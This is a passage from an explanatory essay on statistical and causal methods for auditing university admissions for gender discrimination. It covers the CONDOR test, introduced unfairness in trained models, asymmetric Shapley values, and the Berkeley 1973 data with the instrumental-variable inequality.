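4. Replace the genders with random ones, drawn from a model that predicts gender from the features alone, and measure the association again. Repeat this many times; Ferrara used 1,000 repetitions. If at most 5% of the results are as high as the real one, conclude that gender and rank are associated even at equal features.

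A second test checks whether gender and rank are associated when the features are ignored. Ferrara gives each combination of results a causal interpretation, but every one of these interpretations has a counterexample among the universities above if one treats admission as a ranking with two levels:

| Gender gap overall? | Gap at equal features? | Ferrara's interpretation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
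| no | no | gender has no influence | the two readers with opposite rules |
| no | yes | causally impossible | the two departments with equal overall rates |
| yes | no | gender acts only through the features | the committee that gives women 6 extra points |
| yes | yes | gender acts directly | the simulated university with referrals |

The mistake in the second row can arise even without an unrecorded referral. Suppose gender G is 1 for men and 0 for women, an exam mark is U − G, where U has the same distribution for both sexes, and the university ranks applicants by mark + G. The ranking then depends only on U, so there is no overall gap between men and women, but a man ranks above a woman with the same mark. This example satisfies all of Ferrara's stated assumptions. The proof fails here because it assumes that if gender and ranking have no overall association, no path leads from one to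 the other, but two paths can cancel. Ruling out such cases requires faithfulness, which Ferrara does not state as an assumption. With faithfulness added, the first three interpretations would hold for a ranker that used only gender and the recorded features, provided no hidden factor connects the features with the ranking.

The fourth interpretation depends most on what the records leave out. Ferrara assumes that the ranker used only the recorded features and possibly the protected attribute, since "there is no other type of information available". An unrecorded referral violates this assumption, and its effect would count as direct influence, as it did at the simulated university.

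The proof also does not cover cases where a hidden factor affects both a recorded feature and the ranking. In the rating example, suppose that half of each sex is strong, independently of referrals. Applicants get a high rating 100% of the time if they are strong and have a referral, 60% if only one of these is true, and 20% if neither is. The committee now also interviews applicants and recognises the strong ones. Among applicants with a high rating, it admits 80% of the strong ones and 50% of the others. Among those with a low rating, it admits 30% of the strong ones and none of the others.

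The university then admits 45% of men and 40% of women. At equal ratings, however, it admits women slightly more often than men, by 71% to 70% among applicants with high ratings and by 9% to 7.5% among the rest. Women with high ratings are less likely than men with high ratings to owe them to a referral, and so more likely to be strong. Under Ferrara's scheme, these results would count as a direct influence of gender, although the committee ignores gender and referrals affect only the rating. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) gives an example in which a college accepts a test score as a resolving variable, then warns that the relevant effect may be impossible to calculate from the recorded data when a resolving variable shares hidden causes with other variables.

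Ferrara's experiments support CONDOR as a conditional independence test more than they support the causal interpretation. On artificial data, CONDOR detected the protected attribute's direct influence and raised no false alarms. The supposedly impossible result never appeared when Ferrara and colleagues applied CONDOR to rankings based on real data about criminal defendants and about people's work and income. But those rankings combined a score predicted from the features with one predicted from protected attributes. Both scores predicted the same outcome and would usually favour the same groups, so the effects were unlikely to cancel. None of the rankings constructed for the experiments used unrecorded information other than random noise.

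In a final demonstration, Ferrara and colleagues used outcomes recorded in real data sets as the rankings. For the data on work and income, the ranking was whether people had a high income, and they report that race directly influenced it. But no ranker assigned these incomes from the twelve recorded features. The incomes also depended on things outside the data, possibly including personal contacts, and race may have influenced some of these. The result shows an association between race and income that the twelve features do not explain, which is a weaker finding than a direct influence.

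## Auditing a model trained on the records: changing the gender input and Shapley values

A university may train a model on its past decisions and use it to score new applicants. An auditor can submit the same application to the model twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, which is rarely possible with a committee. Whether this test detects the referral advantage depends on which columns the university used as inputs.

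In the two-department example, unrecorded referrals put men's admission rate 6 percentage points above women's in each department, but both sexes have an overall rate of 44%. Suppose the model outputs a probability of admission and has enough data to match the recorded rates exactly.

| | Model with gender: women | Model with gender: men | Model without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First department | 56% | 62% | 58.4% |
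| Second department | 26% | 32% | 29.6% |
| Average score | 44% | 44% | women 46.9%, men 41.1% |

If gender is an input, changing it from woman to man raises every applicant's score by 6 points. This shows that the model treats men and women differently, but not that the committee did.

If gender is not an input, an auditor cannot test the model by changing it, and two people who apply to the same department always get the same score. But women score 5.8 points higher on average, although the recorded decisions favoured neither sex overall. This is because the model drops men's advantage from referrals but keeps women's advantage from applying more often to the easier department. An auditor who accepts department choice as a resolving variable will probably welcome this, but one who cares about the aggregate gap will object that the university had no such gap before it used the model.

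### Introduced unfairness

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of effect *introduced unfairness*. Its basic measure is the size of the gap between groups in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the training outcomes. For the model without gender, this is 5.8 − 0 = 5.8 points.

They prove that adding the sensitive attribute as an input removes any incentive to introduce such a gap, provided that training rewards the model for outputting the true average outcome. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, two standard training objectives, both do this. The result holds because the best possible model gives each applicant the average result of everyone with the same inputs. If gender is one of the inputs, each of these averages covers only men or only women, so the average of all women's scores equals the women's admission rate.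 If gender is missing, the averages mix men and women, and the women's scores no longer have to average 44%.

Leaving out gender can therefore hurt the group it is meant to protect. In an example by Ashurst and colleagues, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from an initial test. Men and women are equally musical and pass the final test equally often, but 10% of the musical women fail the initial test and none of the musical men do. Without gender as an input, the model gives women lower scores on average. Adding gender lets the model correct for the initial test's bias, which removes the gap.

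The guarantee covers only group averages. In the music example, adding gender raises the score of women who failed the initial test from 0.10 to 0.14, but lowers the score of women who passed it from 0.905 to 0.903. The guarantee also assumes the best possible model, and it can fail when the university turns scores into decisions. If the university with two departments admitted everyone with a score above 50%, it would admit all applicants to the first department and none to the second, and therefore 60% of women and 40% of men. This would happen with or without gender as an input. Changing the gender input would move each score by 6 points without changing any decisions. Admitting each applicant with the predicted probability would preserve the guarantee, but few universities would want to decide admissions by lottery.

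Leaving out gender can also shift part of the referral advantage onto the department. Ashurst and colleagues describe reviewers who value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, a model given only the degree scores mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4, penalising statistics for having more women. An auditor who regards the degree as a fair criterion could easily pass this model. The measure of introduced unfairness would not detect the problem either, because the gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72.

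The same thing happens at the simulated university, where 80% of the applicants to department 0 are men. Among applicants of the same sex, the admission rates of the two departments differ by 34.5 points. A model without gender would predict a difference of 41.4 points, because department 0 also has more applicants with referrals. Its predicted admission rate would be 24.8 points higher for men than for women overall, while department choice contributes 20.7 points to the gap in the committee's own decisions. The auditor needs to know the applicants' gender to notice this, even though the model does not use it.

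Ashurst and colleagues also generated 1,000 random models in which these training objectives could theoretically introduce a gap, and the introduced gap exceeded 0.01 in 16% of them. Real admissions data do not come from random models, so this figure shows only that the effect can occur without unusual numbers.

### When another input carries the advantage

Deleting the gender column does little if other columns reveal gender. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women in each department belong to a certain sports club, and membership does not affect referrals or admission. In the first department, a model that uses department and membership would give members 60.4% and other applicants 56.9%. In the second, the figures would be 31.1% and 27.6%. Men would lead by 2.1 points on average in each department, about a third of the gap in the records. The auditor can find this lead by comparing the average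 scores of men and women in the same department. The auditor can also change the membership input and then ask why belonging to a sports club raises an applicant's score by 3.5 points.

A related problem arises when the model's inputs include both gender and a copy of it, such as a column of titles ("Mr" or "Ms"). Many models could then split the 6-point gap between the two columns in any way without predicting worse. Changing gender alone might reveal all, part or none of the gap, so the auditor has to change both columns together.

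Changing the gender input misses the effect of referrals at the university where they affect admission only through the officers' rating. A model with gender and rating as inputs does not use gender there, so changing it has no effect. The predictions still average 46% for men and 40% for women, because more men have high ratings. The test changes a woman's gender but keeps the rating she received without a referral. To include the referral effect, the auditor would also have to change each woman's rating to what she would have received as a man, which requires a causal model of the ratings.

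### How Shapley values divide a prediction

*Shapley values* offer another way to measure the role of gender in a model. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a model, the players are the input features. The auditor reveals an applicant's features one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

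φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The function v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Frye and colleagues use the *conditional* version, in which v(S) is the average prediction for applicants who share the known features.

For a man who applies to the first department at the two-department university, the model with gender predicts 62%, which is 18 points above the average of 44%. Knowing only that he is a man leaves the expected prediction at 44%, and knowing only his department raises it to 58.4%.

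| Order | Credit to gender | Credit to department |
|---|---|---|
| gender, then department | 0 | 18 points |
| department, then gender | 3.6 points | 14.4 points |
| Shapley value (average of both) | 1.8 points | 16.2 points |

The credits add up to 18 points in each row. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which is one reason they are popular.

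Most software packages calculate a different version, called *marginal* Shapley values, according to *shapr*, a paper on software for Shapley values (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). Marginal values fill in the unknown features from the whole data set and ignore how they relate to the known ones. This can produce impossible combinations of features, such as "never married" with "husband" in Frye and colleagues' example from census data.

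The marginal version is attractive for an audit, though, because it always gives zero to a feature that the model does not use. In the example, it would give the man's gender 3 points in both orders, half of the 6 points that changing the input would show. But it has the same weakness as changing the input, since it would give gender zero if the model relied on the sports club instead.

### Why ordinary values cannot separate the fair from the unfair university

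Conditional Shapley values can give a feature credit because it helps to predict another feature. At the simulated university without referrals, gender makes no difference within a department, but most women apply to the harder department. If the auditor first reveals that an applicant is a woman, the expected prediction falls from 50% to 38.2%. If the auditor reveals her department first, then revealing her gender doesn't change the prediction. The Shapley value averages over both kinds of order, so gender gets credit even though this university has no unfair path.

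This follows from one of the four rules that define Shapley values. The *symmetry* rule requires equal credit for features that are equally informative whatever else is known. The other three rules say that the credits add up to the total, that credits for combined predictions combine in the same way, and that a feature which never changes v gets nothing. *Asymmetric Shapley values* keep these three and drop symmetry. The auditor may then choose a weight w for each order, with weights that add up to 1:

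φ_w(i) = Σ w(order) × [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)]

To look for unresolved discrimination, Frye and colleagues give weight only to orders in which the resolving variables come before gender. With department as the resolving variable and the test score allowed anywhere, three orders remain:

- department, gender, score
- department, score, gender
- score, department, gender

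Gender now gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. At the university without referrals, it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is zero. With unrecorded referrals, gender helps predict who had one, so its value is positive.

Frye and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of their two simulated data sets and found this pattern. The networks' overall accuracy did not reveal the difference, since it was nearly the same for both, at 73.6% and 73.2%. The experiment confirms that the method works when the auditor knows the right resolving variable and no other unrecorded factor interferes. It does not test how often the method would be right about real universities.

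Reversing the order changes what the values measure. In a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues revealed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. The ordinary value for sex was fairly small, but with this order it was the largest of any feature because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. In an admissions audit, revealing gender first would include its effect through department choice. At the two-department university, the audit would then miss the problem entirely, because knowing only an applicant's gender does not help to predict the result.

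### Gender's share of the model's accuracy

The Shapley values so far explain the prediction for one applicant. Averaging them over all applicants would make positive and negative values cancel, so Frye and colleagues instead compute Shapley values for the probability that the model gave to each applicant's actual result, and average those. A feature's average, called its *global* value, is its share of the model's accuracy.

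Accuracy has a slightly unusual meaning here. Imagine that the model makes each prediction by a random draw, so that an applicant with a score of 62% has a 62% chance of a predicted admission. If the score p is also the true chance of admission, the prediction is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When department is added before gender and there are no other features, gender's global value is the accuracy with both features minus the accuracy with department alone. In the first department, accuracy without gender is 0.584² + 0.416² = 51.41%. With gender, it is 50.72% for women and 52.88% for men, or 51.58% on average, since 60% of the applicants are women. In the second department, accuracy is 58.32% without gender and 58.50% with it. Gender therefore adds about 0.17 percentage points in each department.

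This seems tiny for a 6-point gap, but it follows from the way accuracy works. Let q be the share of men in a department and δ the gap between men and women. Men's true chance of admission lies (1 − q)δ above the department's average, and women's lies qδ below it. Multiplying out p² + (1 − p)² gives 1 − 2p + 2p². Knowing gender leaves the average of p unchanged, so accuracy can rise only through the average of p², and the rise is

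2 × [q(1 − q)²δ² + (1 − q)q²δ²] = 2q(1 − q)δ²

For the first department this is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.06² = 0.0017, or 0.17 points of accuracy. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap of 3 points would add 0.04 points, and a gap of 12 points would add 0.69.

The same arithmetic applies to the simulated university. With the corrected formulas and a perfect model, gender's asymmetric value in the data with referrals is about 0.45 percentage points, although men lead matched women by 11.5 points on average. Gender's *ordinary* value in the data without referrals is about 1.4 points. An auditor who used ordinary values could therefore find a value for gender at the fair university about three times as large as the asymmetric value at the unfair one.

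A university could also cite these small numbers to make discrimination seem harmless. At the two-department university, gender accounts for only 0.17 points of the model's accuracy, yet six more men than women get in for every hundred of each who apply to the same department.

### Telling a small value from chance

Such small values are hard to distinguish from zero. Frye and colleagues trained their networks on three quarters of the applicants and calculated the values on the rest. If the two-department university had a thousand applicants, the same split would leave 250 for the calculation. Even if the model's probabilities were exactly right, the standard error of gender's value would be 0.19 points, which is more than the value itself. To get a standard error half the size of the value, the auditor would need about 1,160 held-out applicants, or about 4,600 in total.

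Using the same applicants for training and the calculation does not solve the problem. A model that matches the rates in the sample also reproduces chance differences between men and women, and squaring makes every difference count as positive. With a thousand applicants and no real gap, gender would still get about 0.09 points on average. For an auditor who only wants to know whether a gap exists, it is better to compare admission rates within departments, which needs no model and can use every applicant.

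van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, propose two significance tests for held-out cases. One checks whether a feature's Shapley values for individual cases help to predict the actual outcomes once the values of the other features are known. The other matches cases whose remaining values are similar and shuffles the outcomes among them. The second test makes fewer assumptions but can miss more real effects. Both take the trained model as given, so they ignore the uncertainty that comes from training it on a limited sample.

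Their application to colorectal cancer relapse also shows how much the results can depend on the order. They revealed genes before the stage of the disease because genes influence stage. Two summaries of gene activity were then jointly significant, with a p-value of 0.007, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary version. An auditor should therefore fix the order before looking at the results.

### Choosing the order

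The auditor cannot make this choice by calculation. At the university with the referral-driven rating, the same data give gender a value of zero if the auditor reveals the rating first and 0.18 points if the auditor reveals gender first. Revealing the rating first treats it as a resolving variable, and a university that wants to pass the audit has a strong incentive to argue for doing so.

The order in which features are revealed can also matter for those that are neither resolving variables nor sensitive attributes. In the simulation, the test score's place in the order hardly matters because gender does not affect the score. If women had lower scores because of worse teaching, gender's Shapley value would include that disadvantage only when gender is revealed before the score.

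### Direction and pathway

The global value does not show which gender the model favours. Because the formula squares the gap, a 6-point lead for women would give gender the same 0.17 points as a 6-point lead for men. An advantage of squaring is that opposite gaps do not cancel. At the university where one department welcomes referrals and the other distrusts them, men lead by 6 points in the first and women lead by 6 points in the second, and gender gets 0.18 points.

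The values for individual applicants do have a direction. When department is added before gender, gender adds 3.6 points for men in the first department and subtracts 2.4 points for women, which together make up the 6-point gap. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses such signed contributions to explain the gap between two groups, and tests whether a feature contributes equally to both. In census data on income, most versions of the method found that age and working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

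They use symmetric values, but an auditor can do the same calculation with department first. At the two-department university, gender then contributes 5.8 points to men's lead and department contributes −5.8, so the overall gap is zero. These contributions are more informative to an auditor than the 0.17 points of accuracy.

Neither version identifies the pathway, because a model trained on the records of the committee that rolled a die would give gender the same value as one trained on the records with unreported referrals. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading any Shapley value causally without further assumptions. Frye and colleagues are less careful and describe the method as an unambiguous test for unfair discrimination. It tests for a conditional gap, and whether that gap amounts to discrimination depends on the causal graph.

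### Interactions between features

Two features sometimes predict the outcome better together than their separate contributions suggest. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show that asymmetric values give the credit for such an interaction to whichever feature comes last in the ordering. In one of their examples, the outcome is the product of two independent variables with mean zero. Neither variable predicts anything alone, so the second one gets all the credit, although both matter equally.

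Real data contain such interactions too. In a data set on crime in American communities, Kelen and colleagues found that the share of young people explained 7.6% of the variation in violent crime, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.2%. Together they explained 22.7%, although they are closely correlated and one would expect the second to add little to the first.

In an admissions audit, gender comes after department in the order, so it gets the credit for their interaction. Suppose one department admits 60% of men and 40% of women, the other does the reverse, and half of each sex applies to each department. Gender then gets 2 points of accuracy and department gets none, but if the order were reversed, department would get both points. Crediting gender seems right here, because both departments treat men and women differently, but the auditor can't conclude from this that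 department matters less than gender.

Kelen and colleagues recommend *additive* models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature and so leave out most interactions. In the crime data, the two variables together explained only 10.8% in an additive model. Such a model may suit an engineer looking for the root cause of a fault, but it would be a mistake in this audit because it would find that gender has no effect in the two departments with opposite preferences.

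Their suggestion to explain log-odds instead of probabilities is more useful. Probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the same advantage changes a borderline applicant's chance more than a nearly certain applicant's, which looks like an interaction. On the log-odds scale, the referral advantage at the simulated university is nearly the same for every applicant. However, values on this scale no longer add up to the model's accuracy.

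### Causal versions and software

A newer variant of Shapley values deals with colliders. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood sugar is the collider, because both diabetes and breakfast raise it. Among patients with equally high blood sugar, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast appear to protect against the disease. The cc-Shapley value avoids this by calculating what would happen if someone *set* the other features to their values, instead of observing them.

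This does not fix ordinary Shapley values for an admissions audit. At the simulated university without referrals, gender's cc-Shapley value equals its ordinary value, which is not zero. The method has no rule that puts department before gender, and the result still includes the path through department choice.

Martin and Haufe also state that cc-Shapley and ordinary Shapley values coincide whenever the outcome does not influence the features and no further variable is a common cause. The two-department university is a counterexample, because gender itself influences both department choice and the recorded result. If everyone were assigned to the first department, the average score would be 59%, whereas the people who actually apply there average 58.4%. For a man in that department, gender's cc-Shapley value is therefore 1.5 points and its ordinary value is 1.8. The difference is small, but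 it means an auditor cannot substitute one calculation for the other. The cc-Shapley method also requires a known causal graph without hidden common causes, which an auditor of real admissions can seldom guarantee.

Software by Jullum and colleagues, written for R and usable from Python, now makes asymmetric values easy to compute once the user has sorted the features into a sequence of groups. The user is meant to list causes before effects, but an auditor looking for unresolved discrimination has to enter department before gender, which reverses the causal order. The auditor also has to place the test score in the sequence. At the simulated university, gender's value is 0.46 points if the score is grouped with department and 0.44 if it is grouped with gender. Because the program explains individual predictions, an auditor who wants gender's share of the accuracy has to reverse the sign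 of gender's values for rejected applicants and then average over all applicants.

With many features, there can be too many orders to evaluate one by one. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) group orders that place the same features before the one of interest. In a medical example with about 740 billion permitted orders, this left an average of about 2,000 groups per feature. They also prove that asymmetric values can be quick to compute in some cases where ordinary Shapley values are practically impossible to compute. But their exact methods assume that causes come before effects, so they do not automatically apply to an audit that puts department before gender.

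Sampling is more flexible. With 1,000 random orders, Companeetz and colleagues got within about 8% of the exact values on average, but the relative errors were larger for very small values. Gender's value in an admissions audit is likely to be very small, so an auditor with only a few recorded features should use all the permitted orders instead of a sample.

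## Hidden causes of both department choice and admission: the Berkeley data

Most of the audits described so far compare men and women who applied to the same department. This comparison can mislead if something unrecorded influences both the department people choose and their chance of admission. The best-known case, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, became the standard example in favor of comparing applicants within departments, though a critic soon objected to the method.

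### The 1973 admissions

In the fall of 1973, Berkeley decided on 12,763 applicants to its 101 graduate departments. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated the difference in a 1975 article in *Science*. Chance could not explain the overall gap, but the gap disappeared when they compared men and women department by department. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. Zeitler's talk about the case, *Causality, AI and Ethics*, quotes their comparison with a fishnet with two mesh sizes. All the fish are the same size, but the females try the small mesh and the males the large one, so only males get through.

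Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) reports that they saw a slight bias in favour of women once departments were properly taken into account. But they did not think women had equal opportunities. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes their view that upbringing and education steered women towards fields that were more crowded, had less funding and often led to worse jobs.

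Most later analyses use only the six largest departments, which had 4,526 applicants. These departments admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*.

| Department | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) |
| B | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| C | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) |
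| D | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) |
| E | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) |
| F | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) |

One textbook table gives 520 men in Department B, but the total is 4,526 only with 560.

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, describe these departments as typical of the campus, except that the overall gap is wider. To remove the influence of department choice, they average the departments' admission rates with the same weights for both sexes, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women.

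Almost all of this 4-point lead comes from Department A. *The quantification of Simpsons paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (2021) calculates that it received 20.6% of the applications, and its admission rate was 20 points higher for women than for men. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times, but chance could easily explain the differences in the other five departments. A conditional independence test on all six departments together gives a p-value of about 0.003. So the common summary that the gap vanishes within departments is not quite right for this data set, although the exception favours women.

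### Kruskal's objection

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* points out that holding department fixed makes sense only because of what we know about its causal role. The departments made the decisions, and some were much harder to get into than others. But this knowledge may be incomplete. In an exchange with Bickel published in a 1977 book, the statistician William Kruskal objected that the comparison within departments leads to wrong conclusions if an unrecorded factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. Bhadane and colleagues, who recount the exchange, say that Kruskal gave an applicant's state of residence as an example. They suggest another possible factor, the technical skills a particular department requires.

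To see how the error arises, suppose a university has a mathematics department and a literature department. Half of the women and half of the men are better at mathematics and the rest are better at literature, but the records do not include applicants' strengths. Three quarters of the women apply to the department that suits them, perhaps because they expect to need a strong application. Men choose without regard to their strengths, so only half of them apply to the department that suits them. Both departments raise every man's chance of admission by 10 percentage points.

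| In each department | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who suit the department | 75% | 50% |
| Admitted, if they suit it | 70% | 80% |
| Admitted, if they do not | 30% | 40% |
| Admitted overall | 60% | 60% |

An auditor who compares men and women within departments finds no gap, although both departments favour men. The overall rates are equal as well. If the departments stopped favouring men, they would admit 60% of women and 50% of men, and the same auditor would suspect them of discriminating against men.

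The mistake occurs because department choice is a collider. Gender and academic strengths are unrelated among all applicants, but both influence where people apply. As a result, the women who apply to each department are more likely than the men to be well suited to it.

Something similar may have happened in Berkeley's Department A. Only 108 women applied, compared with 825 men, and these women may have been unusually well prepared. If so, equal treatment would have led to a higher admission rate for women, and the actual 20-point gap could be larger or smaller than the gap equal treatment would have produced. The records do not measure preparation, so they cannot show whether Department A favoured women, favoured men or treated them equally.

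### A referral that also influences where people apply

A professor who recommends a student may also encourage the student to apply to the professor's own department. The referral then affects both department choice and admission, like state of residence, the hidden factor in Kruskal's example. Unlike state of residence in that example, the referral also depends on gender.

Take the two-department university again, where 40% of men and 20% of women have a referral. The first department admits 80% of applicants with a referral and 50% of those without, and the second admits 20% of those without. Now suppose everyone with a referral applies to the first department. Of the people without one, two thirds of the men and a quarter of the women apply there.

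| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have a referral and apply to the first department | 20% | 40% |
| Have no referral and apply to the first department | 20% | 40% |
| Have no referral and apply to the second department | 60% | 20% |
| Admitted by the first department | 65% | 65% |
| Admitted by the second department | 20% | 20% |
| Admitted by the university | 38% | 56% |

This resembles the usual account of Berkeley, with a large overall gap and none within departments. But if everyone had to apply to the first department and the referrals stayed as they are, it would admit 62% of men and 56% of women. The audit misses men's 6-point advantage because few women apply to the first department without a referral, so among its actual applicants, half of the women and half of the men have one. With slightly different numbers, the first department would show a small gap, which could favour either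 sex.

Referrals also contribute to the overall gap. If nobody had a referral and everyone chose departments as people without referrals do now, the university would admit 40% of men and 27.5% of women, a gap of 12.5 points instead of 18. An auditor who treats department choice as a resolving variable would not count the part of this 5.5-point difference that arises because referrals lead more men to the easier department. Someone who accepts department choice as a matter of personal preference might still object to a professor's influence on it.

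### A test that allows for a hidden common cause

Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that remains valid when a hidden factor influences both department choice and admission. People have a gender before they choose a department, and they choose a department before they receive a decision. The test's causal model therefore allows gender to directly affect department choice and admission, and department choice to directly affect admission, but no effects in the opposite directions. It also assumes that gender shares no hidden cause with department choice or admission, and that the way people enter the data doesn't distort the relationships among these three variables.

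If the arrow from gender to admission is missing, gender affects admission only through department choice, so gender is an *instrumental variable*. Researchers use such variables to study the effects of treatments that people choose for themselves. For example, a coin toss might decide which patients a doctor encourages to take a drug. The coin toss is an instrumental variable if the encouragement affects the patients' health only by changing who takes the drug. In the admissions model, gender corresponds to the coin toss, department to the drug and admission to health.

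Pearl showed in 1995 that data from such a model must satisfy the *instrumental-variable inequality*. For admissions, it requires two things of every department d:

P(D = d, Y = 1 | woman) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | man) ≤ 1

P(D = d, Y = 0 | woman) + P(D = d, Y = 1 | man) ≤ 1

In the first line, the first term is the share of all women who apply to department d and get in, and the second term is the share of all men who apply there and are rejected. The second line swaps the outcomes, so the women are rejected and the men get in.

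To see why the first line must hold, suppose everyone applied to department d and it admitted 30% of them. If gender has no direct influence on admission and shares no hidden causes with it, the department would admit 30% of the women and 30% of the men. In reality, only some people apply there, so at most 30% of all women can apply and be admitted, and at most 70% of all men can apply and be rejected. These two shares cannot add up to more than 100%, however the hidden factor affects department choice.

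If the records violate the inequality by more than chance would explain, no version of the model without the direct arrow fits them. If the rest of the model is correct, gender must then affect admission by some route other than department choice. That route could be an unrecorded referral, so this test cannot separate referrals from the committee's own preferences either.

If the records satisfy the inequality, they don't settle whether gender directly affects admission. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, with two genders, two possible results and any finite number of departments, a model without the direct arrow can then reproduce the records exactly. Previously, this had been proved only for two departments. But models with the arrow can also satisfy the inequality, as the university with mathematics and literature departments does even though it gives men 10 extra points. One slide in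 Zeitler's talk wrongly states that the inequality fails whenever sex affects admission.

A hidden common cause also rules out defining fairness by observed admission rates, because a fair university can then have a gender gap in admission rates within departments. A single test, now the inequality, again applies to the other three definitions that Bhadane and colleagues compare.

### The result for Berkeley

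A small sample might violate the inequality by chance even if the true probabilities satisfy it, or satisfy it even if they don't. Bhadane and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method on the six-department data. They started with a *prior* that treats all possible sets of values for 24 probabilities as equally plausible, with one probability for each combination of department, gender and result. They then used the admissions counts to update the prior to a *posterior*, which gives more weight to sets that fit the counts well. Finally, they drew a million sets from the posterior and checked the inequality for each.

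None of the million violated the inequality. The 95% confidence interval for the posterior probability that it holds runs from 0.9999963 to 1. Two conventional statistical tests also did not reject it. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data. Their result neither supports nor contradicts an accusation that the committees discriminated, whereas Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell saw no pattern of discrimination by the committees.

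The data omit most of Berkeley's departments, and women made up a much smaller share of applicants than men, which might reflect hidden selection. Bhadane and colleagues argue that allowing for such selection would not change the conclusion, because it only adds models that could explain the data.

### Bounds on the direct effect in Department A

The size of the possible effect shows how little the inequality rules out. Cai, Kuroki and colleagues (2008), in *Bounds on Direct Effect in the Presence of Confounded Intermediate Variables*, derived a formula for the range of the controlled direct effect, here the difference between women's and men's admission rates if everyone had to apply to the same department. A positive value means that the department favours women. In the model with a hidden common cause, the bounds for department d are:

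lower bound = P(D = d, Y = 1 | woman) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | man) − 1

upper bound = 1 − P(D = d, Y = 0 | woman) − P(D = d, Y = 1 | man)

For Department A, the counts give these probabilities:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to A and got in | 89 / 1,835 = 0.049 | 512 / 2,691 = 0.190 |
| Applied to A and did not get in | 19 / 1,835 = 0.010 | 313 / 2,691 = 0.116 |

The lower bound is 0.049 + 0.116 − 1, or about −0.84. The upper bound is 1 − 0.010 − 0.190, or about 0.80. So Department A could have favoured men by as much as 84 percentage points or women by as much as 80. If there were no hidden common cause, the effect would be the observed difference of 20 points in favour of women.

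The bounds are so wide because only 5.9% of the women applied to Department A, and the records do not show how many of the other 94.1% it would have admitted. If every woman had applied there, the admission rate for women could have been anywhere from 4.9%, with all of the others rejected, to 99.0%, with all of them admitted. For men, 31% of whom applied there, the same reasoning gives a range from 19.0% to 88.4%. The formula compares the lowest rate for one sex with the highest rate for the other.

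The model includes no assumption about how applicants to Department A differ from other applicants, so it cannot rule out that the department, which admitted 82% of its female applicants, would have rejected every woman who applied elsewhere. Few people would believe this, but narrowing the bounds requires further assumptions or more data.

The inequality holds for a department if its bounds on the direct effect include zero, so the test checks whether a direct effect of zero is possible in every department.

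### Why the inequality is hard to violate

Each line of the inequality counts some of the women and some of the men who applied to one department. The sum can exceed 100% only if the share of women applying there and the share of men applying there add up to more than 100%. At Berkeley, no department comes close:

| Department | Share of all women | Share of all men | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
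| B | 1.4% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
| C | 32.3% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| D | 20.4% | 15.5% | 35.9% |
| E | 21.4% | 7.1% | 28.5% |
| F | 18.6% | 13.9% | 32.4% |

Even if Department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 44.4%. No set of admission decisions by these six departments could have violated the inequality. The million posterior samples therefore contain no violations because of where people applied, and they would have contained none even under open discrimination. This makes "undecidable" an appropriate verdict, but it was also the only verdict the test could have produced from these applications.

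Bhadane and colleagues also varied the strength of the prior from 0.01 to 100,000, and the result did not change. This check is less reassuring than it sounds, because a very strong prior of this kind makes a violation impossible in practice, just as the actual application shares do. It spreads each sex almost evenly over the six departments, so the share of men who apply to any one department and the share of women who do add up to about a third.

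The inequality becomes useful when most people apply to the same department. If the same share s of women and men apply to a department, the gap between their admission rates there must exceed 1/s − 1 to violate the inequality. If 80% apply, the gap must exceed 25 points. If 60% apply, it must exceed 67 points, and if half or fewer apply, no gap is large enough. A gap of 11.5 points, like the one at the simulated university, would be detected only if about 90% or more of each sex applied to the department.

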